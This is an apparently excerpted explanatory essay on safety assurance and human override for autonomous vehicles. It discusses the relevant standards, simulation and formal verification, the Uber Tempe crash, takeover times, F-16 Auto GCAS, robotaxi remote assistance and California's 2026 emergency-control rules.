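The 21 metres is the 5.6 metres the car travels during a half-second delay plus 15.6 metres of braking at 4 metres per second squared. The tests with dummies are weaker evidence than they look, even if the company fixes the problem with the dummies' size. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 approaches without a miss show only that the car probably misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, which isn't nearly good enough for a city. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a similar example from drones, the argument that an aircraft is safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the same rule, those flights can't rule out a problem on one flight in 40.

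### What the standards cover

Koopman and Widen compare three standards that deal with different parts of such a case. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a loose cable that cuts off the camera just as someone steps into the road. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, and how controllable the situation is. Controllability is hard to assess when nobody is driving, and the 737 MAX crashes show the danger of engineers being too optimistic about it.

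ISO 21448 covers harm that happens even though nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun, or the engineers may not have thought to require that the car detect someone crawling. Companies following the standard keep looking for unforeseen dangerous situations until they judge the remaining risk reasonable.

UL 4600 is about the safety case as a whole. It covers damage to property and the environment as well as injuries, and gives long lists of things a company might have forgotten. It also strongly recommends adding the risks together, because a car could have fifty hazards that are each tolerable and still be too dangerous. However, it leaves the company some freedom to define "safe", so readers of the case should look at that definition before the conclusion.

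Newer documents add detail to these three without replacing them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025), on the design and testing of automated driving systems.

### Testing in simulation

No company can run enough physical tests to find every dangerous situation, so much of the evidence comes from simulation. In scenario testing, engineers take one situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and vary its details. Six details, such as the child's speed and the wetness of the road, with ten settings each make a million versions. A computer can run these without endangering anyone, but engineers must run them again when they change the vehicle's software.

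A simulation's value as evidence depends partly on whether the simulated world reacts to the car. In an "open-loop" test, the software plans a path from a recording, and engineers compare it with the path the human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, regards such tests as weak final evidence. Software that matches the recorded path may still be unable to recover from its own small mistakes. Some software has also scored well by relying heavily on the car's own motion rather than on camera images. In a "closed-loop" test, the software's choices change what happens next, so a car that brakes late gets closer to a simulated child.

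Even then, the images must affect the software as real ones would. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to imitate a driving simulator's fog with a simple physical formula. The imitation looked much like the simulator's fog, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to it. If two kinds of artificial fog can differ this much in their effect, a company needs to drive in some real fog to check that its artificial fog affects the software in the same way.

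### A number and a reason to believe it

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that a guarantee needs both a figure for the chance that an autonomous system exceeds its limits and a reason to believe that figure, as in other fields where engineers publish and support expected failure rates. The figure of one double failure in 100 million hours takes seconds to calculate, but the reason to believe it would be evidence that the two units share no cause of failure, which takes far more work to gather.

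Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide stronger reasons to believe a system is safe. In formal verification, a computer proves that a program has some property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Programmers have done this for substantial pieces of conventional software, including the core of an operating system. Such proofs could cover the parts of a car that follow explicit rules, such as the logic that switches to the backup brakes.

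Neural networks are harder, and the work by Ghalan and colleagues shows roughly how far researchers had come by September 2026. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated Tesla at 20 miles an hour along a highway and a main road, using one camera. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If a steering error Δδ lasts for *T* seconds at speed *v*, in a car whose axles are a distance *L* apart, the car drifts sideways by about

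*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ / 2*L*

With their figures, the car could tolerate an error of only 0.84 degrees for a little under two seconds. At twice the speed, it could tolerate only a quarter of that error for the same time.

They then took pairs of images from the same spot, one clear and the other in fog, at night or under a low sun, and considered every blend of the two. Their method passes the whole range of blends through the network's layers at once and calculates limits that the steering cannot exceed. On the main road, this covered 133 positions in minutes. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ runs. They used the method to find conditions in which a network trained only on clear images failed, without having to drive the car in them. The method also showed that a network can pass in both clear air and thick fog but be at its worst in moderate fog,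 so testing only the extremes is risky.

This is progress on a very small part of driving. The networks only steered, and the study included no pedestrians. The proof also covers only blended images, and real fog may not look like any of them. Ghalan and colleagues think the method is limited more by the difficulty of describing such disturbances than by the mathematics. Better proof software would therefore help less than one might hope. The result also doesn't provide Aguirre's number, because someone would still have to estimate how often the real world produces an image outside the set.

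Another approach checks the car's movements instead of its whole network. The software calculates every position the car could reach in the next few seconds and tests whether any is unsafe. These calculations are slow, so Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, trained a neural network to do them faster. They report that it loses little accuracy. But if this network sometimes leaves out a position the car could reach, the check is no longer a proof, and the company must again estimate how often the check fails.

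### Arguing for a conclusion you already want

The people who write a safety case usually work for a company that wants to launch. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed, among other things, a culture of "paper safety" and the prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

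The engineer Nancy Leveson argues more generally that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who take the benefits of safety cases seriously, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

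The main reply is to have someone independent examine the case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby agree that good outside reviewers are a defence, but observe that such reviewers usually arrive towards the end, when changing the design is expensive. They want the people writing the case to search for defeaters systematically from the beginning and document what they find. Hawkins also allows for independent review at several points during development.

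Searching for problems isn't enough if colleagues can easily dismiss the results. Boeing's staff discussed false sensor readings at a meeting in June 2016 and concluded that MCAS didn't need a redesign, because its effect was small compared with other systems' reactions to the failure. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each objection, covering its possible impact, the reasons for dismissing it and the assumptions behind those reasons. Boeing had made MCAS's effect four times larger three months before the meeting, so a reviewer who read such a record could have asked why staff thought the effect was small.

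The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how, after the crashes, an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts evaluated the redesigned MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. But the FAA itself was supposed to be a check on Boeing when the aircraft was first certified. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites government auditors who found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not review it in detail. Anyone assessing a robotaxi needs to see the failed tests and dismissed objections as well as the finished safety argument.

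## When does a person's power to take over make the system safer?

Many safety arguments rely on a person who will step in when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that person is likely to do badly. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. That usually meant watching the machine and taking over when something went wrong, which is the hardest part of the job.

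An experienced operator who has spent months watching an automated process may no longer be good at running it, because skill fades without use. Yet something is probably wrong with the plant when she takes over, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

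Watching a machine is also hard. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that people should rely on alarms to detect problems, though somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. Making the machine more reliable makes the person's job harder, because rarer failures give them less practice and less reason to pay attention.

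A driver using level 2 driver assistance is in much the same position as a plant operator, but has only seconds to work out what is happening, while the operator may have several minutes.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

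| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classed Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
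| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Vasquez took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software changed how it classified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also couldn't anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

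The software could brake at up to 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, though early accounts suggested that the car had no means of braking hard. When the software detected an emergency that needed harder braking than this, it waited for one second. Uber's engineers intended the delay to let the software check for a false alarm or the operator take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash when the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

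Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she had glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

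A human override could therefore have worked, but Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might have worked too. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, tested the standard car on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

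Uber had technical reasons for switching the system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers from Uber and Volvo solved both problems.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Previously, one operator watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual. Now one person did both. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

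The research on vigilance doesn't excuse the operator, because she was streaming a television programme rather than letting her mind wander. But the NTSB regarded her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which tends to get worse as failures become rarer. Uber could have predicted that some of its 254 operators in Tempe would stop watching. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away for several seconds. The cameras alert the operators immediately and send a report to a supervisor.

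### Who took the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, but not Uber, with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR reported in *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

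The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seet while she was looking at a messaging app on her work phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the role of people in her position. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone is a person who protects the reputation of the technology by absorbing the blame for an accident over which she had limited control. Elish's main examples are the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the operators shut off pumps that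 were replacing it. Newspapers blamed human error, but misleading readings in the control room had led the operators to think there was too much water.

Vasquez had more control than those operators did. She could see the road and had a working brake pedal, and the NTSB named her failure to watch as the probable cause of the crash. She deserves a share of the blame, but Uber's managers could also have prevented the death, for example by keeping the second operator or checking the recordings they already had. Elish's idea is most useful for explaining why the person nearest the crash was the only one to face a criminal charge. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

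### How long taking over takes

Vasquez had a fifth of a second between the alert and the impact, much less time than drivers in experiments need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the software drives. A warning sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to steer, brake or press a button.

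People took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest volunteers had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. People were a second faster the second time they took over, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. In a handful of studies, people took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the warning included sound than when it was only visual.

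These averages are a poor guide to the people most likely to crash. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that collisions are outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove. A startled driver can grab the wheel in one second and swerve into another car. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and their participants knew they were in an experiment, so the results may not apply to someone who has ignored her car's driving for months.

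Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much warning drivers need. They separate the time a driver takes to begin steering or braking from the buffer needed afterwards to deal with the hazard. Recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. With these warnings, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average and had a buffer of 6 seconds, or about 8.7 seconds in all.

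That figure may be too low. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the researchers recommended at least the longest warning they had tested, so an even longer one might have worked better. But a driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems, a driver has at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over at a planned limit. If she doesn't respond, the system may then begin to stop the car by itself. It may begin sooner only if there is a severe failure. The regulation now allows these systems at up to 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second.

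| Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 1 second (the delay in Uber's software) | 36 metres |
| 2.72 seconds (average takeover) | 98 metres |
| 7 seconds (a common warning in experiments) | 253 metres |
| 10 seconds (UN Regulation 157) | 361 metres |
| 19.79 seconds (slowest average takeover) | 715 metres |

Ten seconds is enough for an average driver with the average buffer of six seconds in Liang and colleagues' calculation. A driver who needs five seconds to take over would have only five left.

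The distances also limit which hazards a system can warn a driver about in time. The radar on Uber's test car had a range of up to 180 metres, about half the distance a car covers in ten seconds at motorway speed. A system can give ten seconds' notice of the end of a motorway, because that is on its map, but probably not of a mattress that has just fallen off a lorry. The regulation therefore requires the system to handle an imminent collision itself. The system's makers have to build in the fast response, as Bainbridge thought they should whenever a failure develops within a few seconds.

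Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed warning with one that adapts to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over and add a buffer, so someone reading a book would get more notice than someone watching the road. The proposal is sensible, but if the car wrongly judges that the driver is alert, it will give her too little warning.

Elish describes how a rule about warning time can also shift blame onto the human operator. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered to have malfunctioned. Regulation 157 partly avoids this because the car must stop safely even if the driver does nothing.

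### Watching the driver

A level 2 system may fail without warning, and the driver is supposed to notice the failure herself. Manufacturers therefore try to check that she is paying attention. Older systems detect pressure on the steering wheel, which shows where her hands are but not where she is looking. Newer ones use a camera pointed at her face.

Liang and colleagues report that a driver's gaze strongly predicts how slowly she will respond, but that bad lighting or something in front of her face can interfere with the camera. They call measures of visual attention "deployment-ready" in one place but list the evidence for them as still emerging in another. Since July 2026 the European Union has nevertheless required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. In the United States, the insurers' research body IIHS rated the safeguards poor on 11 of the 14 driver assistance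 systems it assessed in 2024.

Better driver-monitoring cameras can make a driver look at the road, but they can't give her practice in emergencies or ensure that she understands what she sees.

If supervision worked well, cars with driver assistance should crash less often, since they would combine the machine's steadiness with the driver's judgement. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence of this effect in Nissan and BMW cars. The effect is hard to isolate because cars with these systems often have better headlights and other safety equipment too. By contrast, IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves police-reported crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Emergency braking leaves the driver in charge and acts only when she seems to have missed something. Driver assistance instead relies on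 her to catch the machine's mistakes, which people do badly.

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 led to a long dispute over who is responsible when a driver fails to take over. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive.

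In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% in *Benavides v. Tesla*. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict.

Unlike the prosecution in Tempe, this verdict divided the blame between the driver and the manufacturer, though one verdict sets no rule for other cases. McGee behaved carelessly, and Tesla could foresee that some drivers would. The company had also encouraged drivers to rely on the system. When Tesla introduced automatic steering in 2015, Elon Musk said it was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", as Elish records, while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

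Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, decided that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in difficult moments, so it worked instead on cars that don't need a person to take over.

### A machine that overrides the pilot

The US Air Force has had more success with the opposite arrangement, in which a machine takes control from a person. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on something else, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. Since 2014 many F-16s have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent this.

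The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It acts only when waiting any longer would make a crash unavoidable, rolling the aircraft level and pulling up at about 5 g. A conscious pilot who had seen the ground would normally have pulled up by then.

Its designers gave it three rules, in order of priority:

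1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft in danger itself, for instance by acting on faulty data.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere when a pilot is deliberately flying low or diving at a target.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Preventing crashes is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last in the rules because a system that pulled up whenever a crash was conceivable would ruin training flights and could throw an aircraft into the path of another. Pilots would soon switch it off and lose its protection entirely. The order of the rules means the designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that it could avoid unwanted interventions. Boeing's MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, would have failed the first rule.

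A pilot can override Auto GCAS by holding down a switch on the control stick. A conscious pilot therefore has final authority, but the system can recover the aircraft without any action from the pilot, so it also protects one who has passed out. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

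In 2016, Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues studied test pilots of the automatic recovery system and found that their trust depended partly on the system avoiding unwanted activations. It also mattered that the recovery resembled what a pilot would have chosen, and that the pilots had seen the system work in training. Ordinary drivers might not respond to the same things, because test pilots understand their aircraft unusually well, but drivers also have reason to resent a car that brakes for shadows.

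Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a car's software does. Mountains don't move, so its designers could store them on a map, and climbing is nearly always safe. A car shares the road with people who change direction, and braking hard may cause the driver behind to hit it. Automatic emergency braking is the closest equivalent in cars, and it has to recognise the hazard before it can act.

### When an override helps

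Whether an override makes a system safer depends on how often people use it correctly and how often they use it wrongly. Suppose the machine is about to make a dangerous mistake in a proportion *p* of situations, and that the person corrects a proportion *c* of these mistakes in time. In the remaining situations the machine is right, but she intervenes and causes a dangerous mistake of her own in a proportion *e*. If all these mistakes are equally harmful, the override reduces harm only when

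*pc* > (1 − *p*)*e*

Suppose a machine makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 situations, and the person supervising it corrects half of those mistakes. She prevents 5 mistakes per 100,000 situations. If she also intervenes harmfully once in every 1,000 situations the machine was handling correctly, she causes about 100. Her harmful interventions would have to be rarer than one in 20,000 for her to do more good than harm. If engineers made the machine ten times as reliable, that limit would fall to one in 200,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a person's power to take over can go from making the system safer to making it more dangerous as the machine improves.

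The time a person has to respond mostly affects *c*. She can't correct a mistake if she learns of it a fifth of a second before impact. With too little time, she may also make things worse, since she is partly guessing if she has to act before she understands the situation.

The person taking over also needs information the machine lacks. The operators at Three Mile Island could shut off the pumps, but they had worse information about the cooling water than the automatic system they overrode. A robotaxi passenger knows little about the traffic behind her that the car's sensors don't detect. But she may be the only one who knows that she feels ill, that her child has undone his seat belt, or that the cabin smells of smoke.

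Practice makes people more likely to intervene correctly and less likely to cause harm when they intervene. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or else training them on simulators. Airlines can require their pilots to train in simulators, but carmakers cannot require this of their customers. A design that depends on ordinary owners driving skillfully in an emergency is therefore weak, even if the manual clearly explains what to do.

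It also has to be clear whether the person or the machine is supposed to act. Uber's software held back the brakes for a second to give Vasquez time to act, but nothing signaled this to her. Even an attentive operator might have spent that second expecting the car to brake. The F-16 avoids this confusion because its automatic system acts unless the pilot holds down the switch.

Finally, the system needs a safe default if the person does nothing. She may be asleep or unconscious, or may not have understood the warning. A level 3 car that meets Regulation 157 comes to a stop. Uber's test car carried on towards Herzberg at 40 miles an hour, so avoiding the crash depended on the operator, who wasn't looking at the road.

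A robotaxi passenger meets few of these conditions for steering. She has probably not been watching the road and has no practice in taking over from the car, so giving her a steering wheel could well cause more crashes than it prevented. A pull-over button suits her better. It lets her act on what she knows about herself and the cabin, while the software, which has been tracking the traffic, chooses where to stop. If she presses it by mistake, she usually loses a few minutes. However, nobody is aboard to press it when the car is driving empty to its next customer.

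## How can people outside the vehicle stop or redirect it?

The people who might want to stop or redirect an empty robotaxi include the operator's remote staff, who may be thousands of miles away, and people in the street, such as a firefighter who needs the car out of the way of a fire engine. The firefighter often has to go through the remote staff, so her control over the car depends partly on how quickly they answer.

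### When a robotaxi asks for help

Most of what distant staff do is remote assistance, which means giving advice or permission to a vehicle that still drives itself. Seven American operators described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise ordinary truck drivers. Details vary between companies, but a request usually goes something like this:

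1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It slows down or stops if it has to, and sends a request with a view of its surroundings. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan.
2. The operator's system passes the request to an employee who is free. Waymo uses only people it has certified for that kind of question.
3. The employee replies. She may only have to check whether the cabin is empty, or she may approve the car's plan or suggest a path around an obstacle.
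4. The software compares her reply with what the sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. She takes the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

Waymo says in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. In one case, a Waymo delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

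If the connection fails, Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to pull over, and an Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl before they send a request for help. If staff can't solve the problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

The software is best able to reject bad advice when its sensors can detect what is wrong with it, as with the cyclist. It is less able to do so when it sent the request because it couldn't interpret the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) describes a case the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car either had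 no independent way to detect that the advice was wrong or didn't use it.

### Driving from a distance

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, so delay matters much more. Motional told Markey's staff that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from its cars to its staff and 80 milliseconds to travel back. Motional doesn't drive its cars remotely, but someone who did so over the same connection would see the road about 0.3 seconds late, and her braking would take another 0.08 seconds to reach the car. During that combined delay of about 0.38 seconds, the car would travel about 5 metres at 30 miles an hour, or less than 2 metres at 10 miles an hour. It would travel further while she reacted.

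A poor connection is worse than a slow one. If the picture freezes, nobody is driving unless the software takes over again.

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard establishing how much delay is too much for remote assistance, so each company decides for itself.

| Operator | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
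|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane |
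| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Tesla lets employees drive a car remotely only as a last resort, and only once the car is almost stationary. At such low speeds, a delay in the connection does little harm, and the employee can move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's tool lets specially trained staff edge a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

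Markey's staff object to Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines partly because of the longer delay, but an extra tenth of a second hardly matters for remote assistance, where a reply takes several seconds and the car monitors the road itself. Their objection about local knowledge is stronger. Waymo's Philippine staff need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and someone who has never driven in the United States may be slower to recognise what an American road sign or a school bus requires. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, to a team in the United States.

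### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty at any time. Waymo had just over 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 for each person on duty. Fewer cars per person were moving, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging, but Waymo wouldn't give Markey a ratio.

None of the seven companies would tell him how often staff intervene, either. Waymo argued that the number of requests for help doesn't matter in judging how well its software performs, because the software resolves most of them alone. That may be so, but a city also needs to know how much help the cars would need on a bad day, and Hubbard's figure of about four stuck cars per hundred California rides covers only ordinary days.

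One person can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for replies, which added to the congestion.

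Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, refers to about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since one car can stop many times.

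### How a backlog forms

The number of staff that a fleet keeps busy is

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose that 3,000 cars each send a request every two hours, and that each request takes an employee one minute. Then 25 people are busy on average, and a staff of 70 is more than enough. Now suppose that 1,000 of the cars are in a city that loses power, and that they each send six requests an hour. Those cars need 100 people on average, and the other 2,000 still need about 17.

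| Situation | Requests per hour | Minutes per request | Staff needed | Typical wait in the dark city, with 70 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 1,500 | 1 | 25 | Almost none |
| Power cut | 7,000 | 1 | 117 | 9 minutes |
| Power cut with harder questions | 7,000 | 2 | 233 | Over 40 minutes |

If 17 of the 70 staff are busy with other cities, the remaining 53 can answer 53 cars a minute. With 1,000 cars to serve, each car gets an answer about every 19 minutes instead of every ten, and stands still for the extra nine. If each question takes twice as long, the other cities occupy 33 staff and the remaining 37 work at half the speed, so the wait is several times longer.

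These inputs are invented, and Waymo hasn't published the real ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A staff nearly three times as large as an ordinary day requires can still be far too small when one event affects a whole city. A backup that shares a power supply with the part it backs up has the same weakness.

More staff wouldn't necessarily have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the company handles each car's request separately, because an employee can give a car good advice that it can't follow with another Waymo in front of it.

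The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Managers can take cars off the road before the queue of requests grows too long. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Engineers can also reduce the number of requests, and Waymo has since updated its software to handle unlit traffic signals better. If the cars in the example sent two requests an hour during a power cut instead of six, the whole fleet would need only 50 people.

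Missy Cummings of George Mason University drew a different lesson. She said governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Governments can do this while companies improve their software. A company has good commercial reasons to staff for ordinary days, since it pays for idle employees but the city bears most of the disruption from a jam.

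### What police and firefighters can do

Fire crews can't wait several minutes for a driverless vehicle to move. In August 2025, one got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. A Highway Patrol officer took about half an hour to get into it and move it, according to the Office of Senator Cortese.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, alongside changes to its permits and penalties. They give emergency officials several ways to control a driverless car:

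- **Talking to the operator.** Since July, each company has needed an emergency telephone line and a two-way voice link in every driverless car. Someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds.
- **Using a manual override.** Companies must give emergency crews access to override systems and explain how to use them. Their plans also have to tell crews how to immobilise the car, disconnect its power and remove it from the road.
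- **Clearing an area.** Officials can send companies an electronic order that marks out an emergency zone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, and no more may enter.

The time limits cover the company's response, and solving the problem takes longer. An employee can answer the phone within 30 seconds and still need ten minutes to free the car. The company has two minutes to send its instruction, but a car stuck in traffic will take longer to leave. Even so, a dispatcher who reaches somebody in 30 seconds quickly learns whether she needs to send a tow truck.

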